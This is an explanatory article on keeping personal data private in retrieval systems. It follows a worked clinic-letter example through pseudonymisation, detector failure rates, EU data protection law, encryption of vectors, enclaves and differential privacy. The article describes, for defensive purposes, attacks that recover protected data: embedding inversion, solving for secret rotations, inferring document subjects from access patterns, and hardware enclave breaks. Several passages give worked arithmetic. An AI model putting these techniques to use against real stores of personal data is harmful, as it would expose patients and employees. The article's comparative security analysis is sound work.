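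### What each kind of replacement keeps

Software can delete a personal detail or replace it. The table shows the main options, using an invented patient, Margaret Ellison, as the example.

| Method | Result | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (nothing) | The rest of the text | Who did what, and often the grammar |
| Category label | [PERSON] | The kind of detail | Whether two mentions refer to the same person |
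| Pseudonym | [PERSON_1] | Links between mentions, and the option of restoring the name | Protection if someone obtains the list of codes |
| Synthetic substitute | Clara Whitfield | Natural wording | The reader's ability to tell invented details from real ones |
| Synthetic document | An artificial letter | General patterns | The facts about any real patient |

None of these methods guarantees that a document is anonymous. Deleting every name from a letter anonymises it only if nobody can work out from the rest who it is about. Pseudonymisation is reversible by design, which suits a clinic whose staff need answers about particular patients. Wholly synthetic documents are more useful for developing and testing a system, but Ammann and colleagues warn that they need careful validation, because a generator trained on real records can reproduce parts of those records.

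Ammann and colleagues' matrix of risks and mitigations lists anonymisation and synthetic data, but not pseudonymisation, as defences against users who manipulate a system into revealing stored text. This is probably because a system that restores names in its answers will also restore them for an attacker using the chat. Restoring names therefore needs its own access check.

### One clinic letter, from detection to answer

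Suppose a hospital clinic wants to search its letters using a hosted embedding model. One of them reads:

> Dear Dr Okafor, I saw Margaret Ellison (born 4 March 1961, NHS number 123 456 7890) on 9 May. Mrs Ellison, coxswain of the Saltmere lifeboat, has had chest pain since the rescue of the trawler Silver Tern in January. I have started bisoprolol 2.5 mg.

1. Software on the clinic's own machine looks for identifiers. It finds the NHS number by its pattern and its last digit, which is calculated from the others. A trained network finds names, places and dates from their context.
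2. The software replaces each identifier with a code. "Margaret Ellison" and "Mrs Ellison" both become [PERSON_1], the doctor becomes [PERSON_2] and Saltmere becomes [PLACE_1].
3. It stores the mapping, the list that links codes to real values, in a system that neither the embedding provider nor the vector database can reach.
4. The clinic sends the altered letter to the embedding model and stores the vector with the altered text.
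5. A doctor asks, "What did we prescribe for Margaret Ellison?" Local software consults the mapping and sends the question out as "What did we prescribe for [PERSON_1]?"
6. The language model answers that [PERSON_1] started bisoprolol 2.5 mg, and local software puts the name back before the doctor sees it.

The fifth step is easy to overlook, but without it the embedding provider would receive the patient's name in the question, and the search would look for a name that no longer appears in any letter. The software also has to recognise variants of a name. A doctor who types "Maggie Ellison" gets the right letter only if the mapping connects that name to [PERSON_1].

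Codes also have to be unique across the collection. If the numbering restarted at [PERSON_1] in every letter, thousands of patients would share that code. Even with unique codes, an embedding model may give [PERSON_1487] and [PERSON_1478] almost the same vector, because the codes have no meaning. An exact keyword search or a filter on the patient's code would probably find the right person more reliably than vector similarity.

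The clinic needs to decide separately how to handle dates, because replacing them with codes makes it impossible to work out how long the patient had been in pain. It could instead move all of one patient's dates by the same number of days. This preserves the intervals, but the dates are wrong until local software moves them back.

### Consistent and changing substitutes

If [PERSON_1] replaces Margaret Ellison's name in all fourteen of her letters, a doctor can search for that code and find her whole history. Someone who steals the store can also use the code to link the letters, so identifying her in one identifies her in all fourteen. Giving her a new code in each letter prevents this, but then a search for one code finds only one letter. A compromise is to give her a different code in each department, so that a thief can't use the codes to link her cardiology letters to those from the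 fertility clinic.

Consistent replacement within a single text clearly helps the language model. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of replacement using GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. On stories that require several steps of reasoning, the model scored 0.70 with numbered codes, 0.58 with category labels and 0.52 when a single marker replaced every detail. Telling the model that the text had been anonymised made no consistent difference.

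Random replacements can also destroy the content of a document. Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, give an example from a method that adds random noise to sensitive words. In one conversation, the method changed a patient's "I am 32 year old male" to "29 Mathilde Stadt male" and replaced the names of three treatments with words such as "Wanting" and "Allegedly". A doctor searching for those treatments would not find the conversation.

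### How many identifiers detectors miss

Tests on short messages overstate how well detectors handle whole documents. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested five existing tools on synthetic contracts, certificates, business letters, personnel records and medical discharge summaries in Russian and UK English. The table shows the best existing tool for each language.

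| Text | Tool | ID and account numbers found | Names, addresses and organisations found | Texts with a whole value left visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian, short texts | pii-guard | 97.7% | 99.5% | 0.7% |
| Russian, documents | pii-guard | 92.4% | 73.4% | 60.8% |
| UK English, shorter texts | GLiNER Guard | 96.4% | 98.7% | 4.0% |
| UK English, documents | GLiNER Guard | 95.4% | 88.9% | 58.3% |

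Part of the Russian drop occurred because pii-guard doesn't look for organisations, and the short texts contained none. When only the kinds of detail it is built to find are counted, it left a value visible in 31.5% of documents. GLiNER Guard's mistakes are more worrying for a clinic, because it sometimes masked a person's full name but missed the same name in a signature or after a title. In the example letter, such a mistake would hide "Margaret Ellison" but leave "Mrs Ellison" visible.

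GLiNER Guard left a value visible 38.3% of the time on clean UK documents and 86.0% of the time on documents with typing errors, double spaces and unusual number formats. A single wrong digit can make an NHS number fail the arithmetic check that detectors rely on, even though a person could still recognise whose number it is.

Length also matters. If a detector finds each value with probability r and its misses are independent, the chance that a document with n values has at least one miss is

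1 − rⁿ

If the detector finds 99% of values (r = 0.99), the chance that it misses at least one is 1% for a message with one value and 23% for a document with 26, the average in the UK set. To keep that chance below 2% for such documents, the detector would have to find about 99.92% of all values.

The same results show how much would remain in a large collection. Suppose the clinic has 100,000 letters with as many identifiers as the UK test documents. They would contain about 1,264,000 ID and account numbers and 1,317,000 names, addresses and organisations. At GLiNER Guard's rates, the software would fail to hide fully

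1,264,000 × 0.046 + 1,317,000 × 0.111 ≈ 204,000

of them, or about two per letter. Some of these would be partly hidden, such as an address with its postcode removed but its street still visible.

Beskorovainyi then combined the two tools and added further rules, such as masking every other mention of a name once the program finds it. The combined program left a whole value visible in 0.2% of UK documents and 0.3% of Russian ones. It found 99.98% of the UK names, addresses and organisations. At that rate, it would miss about 260 in the clinic's letters.

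That figure is probably too optimistic for real letters. Beskorovainyi developed the program on documents from the same generator that produced the test set, and did not test it on real documents. On an outside collection of shorter UK texts, it found 98.3% of names and addresses. At that rate, it would miss about 22,000 in the clinic's letters. A clinic can get a better estimate by having staff check a few hundred of its own letters.

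### Putting names back into the answer

Two small language models wrote 760 English summaries and replies from UK documents, and the program restored the right value for all but one of the codes they used. In Russian, where names change their endings with their role in the sentence, the program restored about 94.6% of names correctly. About a quarter of the Russian answers contained at least one wrong name, usually because the program produced the wrong form of a surname.

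Language models can also invent codes. One of the two models invented 21 codes in its answers about the UK documents, and these have no original values to restore. An invented code that matched a real patient's would be more dangerous, because the software would insert that patient's name. Restoring only the codes that appeared in the retrieved passages or the question would reduce this risk.

### Effects on search and answers

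Replacing every name, place and product can remove the words that make a document easy to find. Zhu and colleagues tested this on doctor–patient conversations and the Enron emails by running the same searches before and after replacement and counting how many of the original top five results remained. They also asked the system questions designed to extract private details, and measured how many it revealed. The table gives the results of the search test for one embedding model, bge-large-en-v1.5.

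| Treatment | Medical: top five kept | Medical: details revealed | Emails: top five kept | Emails: details revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23% | 100% | 63% |
| General description for every detected detail | 51.4% | Not reported | 41.1% | Not reported |
| Paraphrase | 18.8% | 19% | 39.7% | 26% |
| Random noise | 44.6% | 21% | 54.9% | 48% |
| Selective replacement | 75.2% | 17% | 69.5% | 33% |

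Zhu and colleagues' own method, selective replacement, scores each detail by how much it reveals about the person and how much the document's meaning depends on it, then replaces only the details whose score is above a threshold. In one conversation, it replaced the patient's age and sex but kept the names of the medicines. Replacing every detail changed each medicine's name to "a medication", which did little to hide the patient's identity and made the doctor's advice useless.

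Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method protects privacy about as well as full replacement, but they do not report how many details full replacement revealed. Their search measure also counts any change in the results as a loss, even if the new passages are equally relevant, so it is a better guide to how much replacement changes the results than to how often users would get a worse answer.

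Deußer and colleagues found an even larger effect on answers. They used RGB, a test that gives a language model a question and passages that may contain the answer. When numbered codes replaced names and other details in both the question and the passages, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32, even though software restored the original values before scoring. The other four models also scored much worse.

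This test probably exaggerates how much replacement would worsen answers for a clinic that hides only its patients' details. RGB inputs contained an average of about 79 names and other details, and the software replaced public facts along with private ones. In a different test, it replaced "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses, and the model chose the wrong answer. A clinic has no reason to hide those words, and it can also keep a list of medicines, diseases and public institutions for the software to leave alone.

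In *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) compared replacing personal details before embedding with replacing them only in the finished answer. They measured how closely summaries of BBC news articles matched summaries written from the original text. Deleting details before embedding gave a score of 0.47 out of 1, and deleting them from the answer gave 0.93. Waiting until the answer therefore gives the reader a better summary, but it doesn't protect the embedding step, because the embedding provider and the vector database have already received the full text.

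A language model scored how much private information remained in the BBC articles, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave them 8 when personal details were deleted and 36 when the same details were replaced with category labels. The model was instructed to count placeholders as entities, so it may have treated a label such as [PERSON] as a leak.

None of these four studies tested search in which documents and questions used the same codes, as in the clinic's procedure. Bodea and colleagues fixed in advance which document the system would retrieve, and Deußer and colleagues supplied the passages directly. A clinic would have to measure the effect on its own search by running the same questions on the original and the altered letters.

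### Identifying people from what is left

After replacement, the letter still describes a lifeboat coxswain who has had chest pain since the rescue of the trawler Silver Tern. The town's name is gone, but a local newspaper report of the rescue would be enough to identify her. Rare events like this are hard to detect automatically, because "trawler" and "rescue" are ordinary words that are harmless in most letters.

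Several common facts together can have the same effect. Among 50,000 patients, about 25,000 are women. If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, about 310 of them were born in 1961. If one in 500 has a particular heart condition, the expected number of patients matching all three facts is less than one. Anyone who knows these facts about a patient can therefore often pick out the right record.

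Replacing names doesn't change a doctor's writing style, which can still identify the doctor. Song and Raghunathan had already identified authors from sentence vectors. Patients' own emails and complaints carry the same risk.

Language models make it easier to infer personal details and identities from text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues had models infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues linked pseudonymous accounts to named people or to other accounts. In the best case, their system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none of the true matches.

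Both experiments used posts that people had written about their own lives and interests, often over a long period. A single clinic letter contains less identifying detail, but fourteen letters linked by one code come closer to that amount. A clinic could also use a language model defensively, by running it on its own machines to infer who a letter is about and then removing the details that the model relied on.

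Defenders of pseudonymisation reply that the risk depends on who holds the data. The receptionist in Saltmere would recognise the coxswain. An embedding provider on another continent has no mapping and little reason to look for her, although it could search the web for the rescue. A thief who publishes the letters makes them available to everyone who knows her. The clinic therefore has to consider who might obtain the letters later, not only who receives them first.

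### European law on pseudonymised data

European data protection law has moved towards the same view. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified by any means someone is reasonably likely to use. It treats pseudonymisation as a safeguard and requires the organisation to store the mapping separately and protect it. Truly anonymous information falls outside the regulation.

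The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published its *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* for consultation in January 2025. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), pseudonymised data remain personal data if the organisation or someone else can link them back to a person. A summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, *EDPB at a glance* (2025), adds that an organisation can replace or delete identifiers, depending on its purpose. The consultation has closed and the January text predates an important judgment, so organisations should look for a later version before relying on it.

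On 4 September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

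The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The data remained personal for the SRB, which held the key. The Court also held that the duty to tell people about recipients depends on the organisation's own position when it collects the data, so the duty applied to the SRB even though Deloitte saw only codes. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

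The altered letters therefore remain personal data for the clinic, and so do their vectors as long as the clinic can link them to patients. The clinic still has to tell patients who receives their data. Whether the letters are also personal data for the embedding provider depends on whether the provider could reasonably identify the patients. The Silver Tern and every name the detector missed would weaken the clinic's case that it could not. The clinic would be unwise to drop its data protection contract with the provider because of the judgment.

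The EDPB followed with its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, open for comment until 30 October 2026. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, explains that under this draft the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators in February 2026 to reject that change, arguing that it went beyond the Court's judgment and would weaken protection. Organisations should check the outcome of that proposal before relying on it.

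An anonymisation method that regulators accept in one case may fail in another. Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, made this point to the Commission about plans for Google to share search data with competitors. The plans concerned anonymising the people who typed the searches, but the GDPR would still protect other people whose details appeared in the data. The same applies to a clinic's search logs, because removing the doctor's name from a question doesn't anonymise the patient it mentions.

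The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, published guidance on RAG in 2025, titled *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*. It advises organisations preparing documents for embedding to remove or anonymise any personal data the system doesn't need. Embedding personal data and storing the results needs its own legal basis, and an organisation must check whether making documents searchable by meaning still serves the purpose for which it collected them. For example, a clinic that wrote letters to treat patients can't assume it may also use them to assess its staff.

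The DSK also warns that a language model may combine details from retrieved passages with information about the same person from its training data, and that the answer may not show this. Pseudonyms make such combinations harder. The guidance lists poisoning and membership inference among the attacks on stored data that organisations should consider, but it does not mention embedding inversion. It mainly concerns systems that an organisation runs entirely on its own machines, so it does not settle every question for a clinic that uses a hosted embedding model.

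### Erasing vectors and mappings

The DSK considers erasure much easier in a vector database than in a language model, because each entry has an address and the operator can delete it directly. People also keep the right to see their data after it has been pseudonymised. According to PPC Land's account of the January 2025 guidelines, an organisation can refuse access only if it shows that it can't identify the person. A clinic that keeps a mapping between pseudonyms and patients can identify them, so it can't refuse.

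Suppose Margaret Ellison asks the clinic to erase her data. The clinic may have a legal duty to keep the original letters as medical records, but that doesn't necessarily justify keeping a searchable copy. To remove the copy, the clinic should use the mapping to find every chunk that contains [PERSON_1], then delete the text and vectors of those chunks. It should delete the mapping entry last, because it needs the entry to know which code was hers. If she had a different code in each letter, the mapping would have to list them all.

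A search for the code won't find the places where the detector missed her name, so the clinic also has to search the stored text for "Ellison", her date of birth and her NHS number. If it keeps only vectors, it can't search the text, so it needs a separate record of which letter each vector came from.

The clinic has to delete both the mapping entry, which shows she was a patient, and her letters, including the one about the lifeboat. Copies can also survive in backups, search logs and the embedding provider's temporary storage. Some vector databases hide a deleted entry at first and remove it from the disk only during a later clean-up, so the clinic should find out when the clean-up runs.

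If someone corrects a wrong dose in a letter, the old vector still represents the uncorrected text. The clinic has to embed the corrected chunk and delete the old vector.

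## Encrypting text and vectors, 2025 to 2026

Encryption could protect the details that pseudonymisation misses, but an embedding model can't process encrypted text and an ordinary vector database can't compare encrypted vectors. One machine therefore normally has to hold the unencrypted text, and another the unencrypted vectors. Anyone who controls either machine while it holds this data can copy it.

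### What ordinary encryption covers

Encryption in transit protects data travelling over a network, and encryption at rest protects data on disks and in backups. Neither protects data in use, meaning data in a computer's memory while a program is working on them. If an employer uses outside companies to embed, store and answer questions about its handbook, these two kinds of encryption don't protect the handbook while those companies' programs are processing it.

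| Step | What encryption stops | Who can still read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the chunks | Eavesdropping on the network | The embedding provider |
| Embedding | Nothing | The embedding provider |
| Storage | Theft of a disk or backup without the key | Anyone with a working login |
| Search | Nothing | The database provider |
| Answering | Eavesdropping on the network | The language model's provider, for the retrieved chunks |

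Encryption at rest does not protect against a thief with a stolen password, because the database decrypts records for any program that logs in. Some providers let customers hold the encryption key and withdraw it to cut off access. Until a customer does so, the provider's machines still use the key during every search.

According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), the major vendors encrypt vectors only on disk and in transit. Software for searching encrypted vectors exists, but customers generally have to add it themselves.

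### Embedding locally and encrypting before upload

An organisation that runs its own embedding model can encrypt everything before sending it off-site. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo et al., 2026) describes such a system.

1. The user's computer embeds each document. It encrypts the text with AES, a standard cipher, and the vector with CAPRISE, a method that roughly preserves distances.
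2. The cloud provider stores both.
3. When the user asks a question, the user's computer embeds and encrypts it. The provider's server finds the nearest encrypted vectors and returns the matching encrypted documents.
4. The user's computer decrypts the documents and passes them to a language model.

The storage provider never receives the key or any readable text. The user still has to trust the computer that holds the keys, and the language model's host if the model runs elsewhere.

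Many organisations could avoid searching in the cloud. A vector of 768 numbers at four bytes each takes about 3 kilobytes, so the handbook's three hundred vectors need less than a megabyte and a million vectors need about 3 gigabytes. An ordinary computer can hold and search that many. An organisation could keep the vectors on its own machine, store the text in the cloud encrypted with AES, and fetch only the chunks it needs. The provider would see which encrypted chunks the organisation fetched, but would have no vectors to invert.

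### Encryption that preserves approximate distances

For larger collections, or for users without a suitable machine, CAPRISE lets the provider do the search. It multiplies each vector e by a secret number s and adds random noise λ:

e′ = s·e + λ

The user sets a tolerance, β. The noise is at most 3sβ/8 long for stored vectors and sβ/8 for questions, so the total noise in any comparison is at most sβ/2. If one chunk is closer to the question than another by more than β, it remains closer after encryption. Chunks whose distances from the question differ by less than β may switch order.

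The method added little time in Ye and colleagues' own tests, where embedding 128 texts took about 80 milliseconds and encrypting the vectors took another 15. They also used vec2text to try to reconstruct the texts from the encrypted vectors. The BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 83 to 12, but the reconstructions still contained about half of the original words.

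Ye and colleagues also want to hide the distances between stored vectors, because these show which documents are similar. Their noise hides them only partly, since by the same arithmetic it can't reverse the order of two distances that differ by more than 1.5β, or 0.3 at their setting. A curious provider could still see the broad groups in a collection.

Hiding the questions adds more overhead. The user's computer can add extra noise to each question, but it must then fetch more results to be sure of getting the right ones. With 100,000 stored vectors of 768 numbers each, it had to retrieve between 58 and 258 documents to get the true top five, depending on the amount of noise. With 1,536 numbers per vector, it had to retrieve between 145 and 982.

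The secret number s adds almost no protection. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* that an attacker can remove a secret scale by normalising, or dividing each vector by its length. If s is 7, the question about parental leave changes from (1, 2, 2) to (7, 14, 14). These vectors have lengths 3 and 21, so both normalise to (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). CAPRISE's protection against inversion therefore comes from its noise.

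### Why a secret rotation fails

Other schemes rotate all the vectors by the same secret amount. Search works exactly as before, because a rotation changes neither lengths nor angles. In matrix form, a rotation R satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. For a question q and a chunk c,

(Rq)·(Rc) = qᵀRᵀRc = qᵀc = q·c

Setting q equal to c shows that lengths stay the same too, so every cosine similarity is preserved.

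An attacker who has both the original and the rotated versions of enough vectors can calculate R. For vectors of d numbers, the attacker puts d originals into the columns of a square matrix E and their rotated versions into the columns of V. Then V = RE. If the originals are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), E has an inverse, and

R = VE⁻¹

The attacker can then turn any other stored vector v back into the original, Rᵀv, and apply an ordinary inversion attack.

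Suppose the employer's secret rotation turns (x, y, z) into (z, x, y).

| Chunk | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Parental leave | (2, 3, 6) | (6, 2, 3) |
| Sick pay | (6, 2, 3) | (3, 6, 2) |
| Parking | (6, −3, 2) | (2, 6, −3) |

The attacker knows that the first rotated number must equal ax + by + cz for some fixed a, b and c. The three chunks give three equations:

2a + 3b + 6c = 6

6a + 2b + 3c = 3

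6a − 3b + 2c = 2

The only solution is a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so the first rotated number is z. Solving for the second and third numbers in the same way reveals the whole rotation.

An attacker with fewer than d pairs can still match many protected vectors to their documents. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) tested the attack on 192-dimensional vectors, trying to match each protected vector to its document among 10,000. With 192 pairs, the attack recovered the rotation almost perfectly. With 100 pairs, the estimate was still rough, but the right document always ranked first. With 50 pairs, it ranked first 72% of the time.

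Pairs are easy to make if the embedding model is public, because anyone who knows a chunk's text can compute its original vector. Someone who obtained the stored vectors could then, as in the ALGEN attack, use pairs from the handbook against personnel files whose vectors were rotated the same way.

### Outside tests of distance-preserving schemes

Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, attacked three published schemes using the designers' own code. One, from the software company IronCore, was a form of distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE), the family that includes CAPRISE. The other two were built to keep groups of users apart by transforming each group's vectors differently.

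All three schemes kept the groups apart. Every unprotected search returned at least one document that the user was not allowed to see, but no protected search did. However, an attacker with 200 to 400 pairs could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the original top ten search results. Longer vectors didn't help, because embeddings vary mainly along a limited number of directions. In the largest model's 1,024-dimensional embeddings, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. Attackers could also forge searches on another group's documents using up to 1,800 pairs.

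These figures measure search results, not recovered text, and apply only to an attacker who has obtained pairs from the group under attack. Even without pairs, a provider could sort the stored vectors by group almost perfectly. Nouyep and colleagues also warn that methods for aligning vector spaces without matching pairs might learn such transformations, but they did not test this.

They suggest changing the keys regularly so that an attacker collects fewer pairs under each one. Kurilenko's results for his own scheme, SHARD, show a limit to this. SHARD leaves part of each vector unrotated and rotates the rest differently in different parts of the collection. An attacker with copies from before and after a key change could match at least 99.96% of the records that appeared in both, using the unrotated part or the length of the rotated part. A single rotation of the whole vector has a related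 weakness, because the similarities between stored records stay the same under every key.

### What the search results reveal

Even if the encryption can't be broken, a provider can usually see which records each search returns. Records that often come back together are probably about the same subject. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called SAGE that exploits this pattern.

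SAGE measures how closely two records are linked by dividing the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned either. If one encrypted record appeared in three searches and another in four, with two searches in common, the link is 2/5. SAGE then groups the records by these links. The attacker needs some outside knowledge, such as the subjects of a few records, to name the groups.

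In the main test, SAGE used observations of 2,000 searches, each returning 100 records, and the known subjects of 1% of the collection. It assigned the right subject to 84% of news articles, which had four possible subjects, and to 47% of medical exam questions, which had 21. With no known records and only the approximate size of each subject, it got 67% of the news articles right but only 7% of the medical questions, which was worse than always guessing the most common subject.

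Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Quiver, a search system that uses DCPE. At the strongest noise setting, Quiver found only 69% to 77% of the records that an exact search would have returned. The noise harmed the SAGE attack much less. With 1% of the subjects known, SAGE lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on every collection.

A RAG system that retrieves five chunks at a time reveals less per search than these tests did. SAGE also recovers subjects, not text. But a subject can itself be sensitive, for instance if a provider can tell that a company's lawyers have started searching for material on redundancies.

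### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. To search privately, the user encrypts each number in the question's vector and sends the results to the server. The server multiplies them by the numbers in a chunk's vector and adds up the products:

Enc(q₁)c₁ + Enc(q₂)c₂ + Enc(q₃)c₃ = Enc(q·c)

The user decrypts the answer, which is the dot product. The server has calculated this score without access to the question or the result. Encryption barely affected accuracy in Kurilenko's 315 trials with CKKS, a common scheme for approximate arithmetic. The largest error was about two millionths, and the top result never changed.

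In this version the stored vectors are still readable, which is a problem if the employer distrusts the provider. *PRAG* (2026) describes a system in which the user also encrypts the stored vectors, and the server clusters and searches them in encrypted form. This requires multiplying encrypted numbers together, which is much slower. Kurilenko thinks it requires too much computation for finding the best matches among a million documents.

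Who can decrypt the data also matters. In *GoldenRetriever* (2026), the server that runs the language model creates the keys and keeps the secret one. The retrieval server can't read the questions on its own, but the two servers could if they worked together, so an organisation that rents both from the same company would gain little protection.

### Private retrieval

Even when the question's vector is encrypted, the server can learn about the question if it sees which document the user then fetches. Private information retrieval hides this choice. Its basic form is slow because the server has to process every record for every request. Skipping a record would reveal that the user hadn't asked for it.

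*Spruce* (2026) compares five private search systems on the same computer with the same embedding model. RemoteRAG, which combines noise with homomorphic encryption, took 5 to 14 seconds per search across four document collections. Another ran out of memory at 256 gigabytes on the three collections with millions of documents. A third took about three minutes on one collection. Spruce took between 0.06 and 1.09 seconds and kept 94% to 97% of the ranking quality of an ordinary search. It uses multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. It saves time by searching only about a fifth of the collection.

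Spruce's designers ran this comparison, and the times exclude preparation such as building the index. Even so, private search on large collections is now fast enough for a chatbot, where users already wait a few seconds for an answer.

Many of these systems assume that the server follows the protocol but tries to read what it can. A malicious server could also leave out a relevant document or return a different one. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (Tremblay Thibault, 2026) presents a protocol that hides the user's question and lets the user check that the server searched the collection correctly. The server first commits to the stored vectors, so it can't change them later without detection. To reduce computation, the protocol stores each number in a vector in three bits, which largely preserved search and answer quality.

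Searching a collection the size of a clinical reference work took one to three minutes of server time. That might be fast enough for a lawyer researching a sensitive case, but not for a receptionist with a patient on the phone. The protocol protects the question and the integrity of the results, so an employer that wants to hide its documents from the provider needs a different method.

### Hardware enclaves

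An enclave is a protected area of a computer in which programs can work on readable data while the processor keeps memory encrypted. The computer's owner, including a cloud provider's administrators, isn't supposed to be able to look inside. Before sending data, the customer can ask for an attestation, a statement that identifies the software running in the enclave and is signed with a key built into the processor.

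Inside the enclave, the embedding model receives unencrypted text and the database compares unencrypted vectors, so accuracy doesn't change. Searches run much faster than under homomorphic encryption. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software in the enclave. The provider may still see when the customer searches and how much data comes back.

Recent attacks have weakened the claim that customers don't need to trust the provider. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all published in autumn 2025, use inexpensive devices placed between a processor and its memory. Together they defeated protections from both Intel and AMD. TEE.fail also extracted attestation keys, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors disclosed in January 2026, let someone who controlled the host computer interfere with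 programs inside a protected virtual machine without physical access.

AMD issued fixes for StackWarp, but Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks out of scope for their enclaves. Enclaves are still useful against remote intruders and most dishonest employees of a provider, but they are weaker against a provider, or a government with access to the provider's building, that is willing to tamper with the hardware.

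### Adding noise

Noise needs no key and no special database. The organisation adds a random number to each entry of a vector before storing it:

e′ = e + σz

Here z is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Every entry changes, so the total length of the noise across 768 entries is about σ√768. A σ of 0.01 therefore adds noise of length about 0.28 to a vector of length 1.

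Morris and colleagues tested this defence in 2023 and found that a σ of 0.01 stopped most of the reconstruction while hardly affecting search. Feng and colleagues repeated the test on a sample of scientific abstracts cut to 32 tokens and got similar results. In the table, NDCG measures the quality of the search ranking from 0 to 1, and ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between the original and the reconstruction from 0 to 100.

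| σ | Search quality (NDCG) | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.243 | 80 | 94 |
| 0.001 | 0.242 | 55 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 0.230 | 5 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 0.206 | 1 | 22 |

CAPRISE seems to offer about as much protection against inversion as a moderate amount of ordinary noise. Once an attacker has removed the secret scale, the noise CAPRISE adds to a vector of length 1 has a length of about 0.075, which is between the lengths for noise levels 0.001 and 0.01 in the table. The BLEU score of 12 that Ye and colleagues reported also falls between the scores for those two levels.

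The table shows how well an existing attack works on noisy vectors, but it doesn't cover attacks trained on such vectors. An attacker can also reduce the noise by averaging. If an organisation embeds the same page 25 times with fresh noise each time, someone who has all 25 versions can average them to cut the noise to a fifth. The organisation should therefore add noise once and reuse the result. Ammann and colleagues caution that noise doesn't necessarily improve protection by much.

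### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces such tests with a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer from the noisy output. In its local form, it compares any two possible inputs x and x′. If M is the process that adds the noise and O is any set of outputs, then

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

A small ε means that the output is almost equally likely whichever text went in. This is a very demanding condition for search, because a letter about chest pain and a page about parking would have to produce nearly indistinguishable vectors. Kurilenko measured the effect on search quality using a closely related definition. At an ε of 1, the NDCG was at most 0.011, so search had practically stopped working. Search quality matched SHARD's only at an ε of 32,768, where an attacker could link at least 99.5% of the noisy vectors to their originals.

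Metric differential privacy relaxes the condition by multiplying ε by the distance d(x, x′) between the two inputs:

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

With an ε of 10, two texts whose vectors are 0.1 apart can differ in probability by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. For texts 1 apart, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. The guarantee can make it hard to tell two similar letters apart, but it does little to hide what they are about. The ε values from the two definitions also can't be compared with each other.

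One way to meet the metric condition is to draw Laplace noise z, which has a probability density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖). The noise is spread evenly in all directions, although some directions reveal more about a person than others.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARSE, a system that adds more noise to the vector entries that best reveal what the user wants to protect, and less to the others. The user first names what to protect, such as diseases or place names. SPARSE takes sentences that contain such words and makes copies without them. To find the entries that need more noise, it trains a small network to distinguish the originals from the copies using as few vector entries as possible.

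The table compares evenly spread Laplace noise with SPARSE on a search task with financial questions. Leakage is the percentage of sensitive tokens that vec2text recovered, and search quality is NDCG on a scale from 0 to 100.

| ε | Leakage, even noise | Leakage, SPARSE | Search quality, even noise | Search quality, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.2 | 31.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
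| 40 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| No noise | 77.4 | 77.4 | 33.6 | 33.6 |

SPARSE does better on both measures at every setting, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. At an ε of 20, search works almost as well as it does without noise, but an attacker still recovers more than half of the sensitive tokens. Adding enough noise to reduce that share to about a third also lowers search quality by almost a third.

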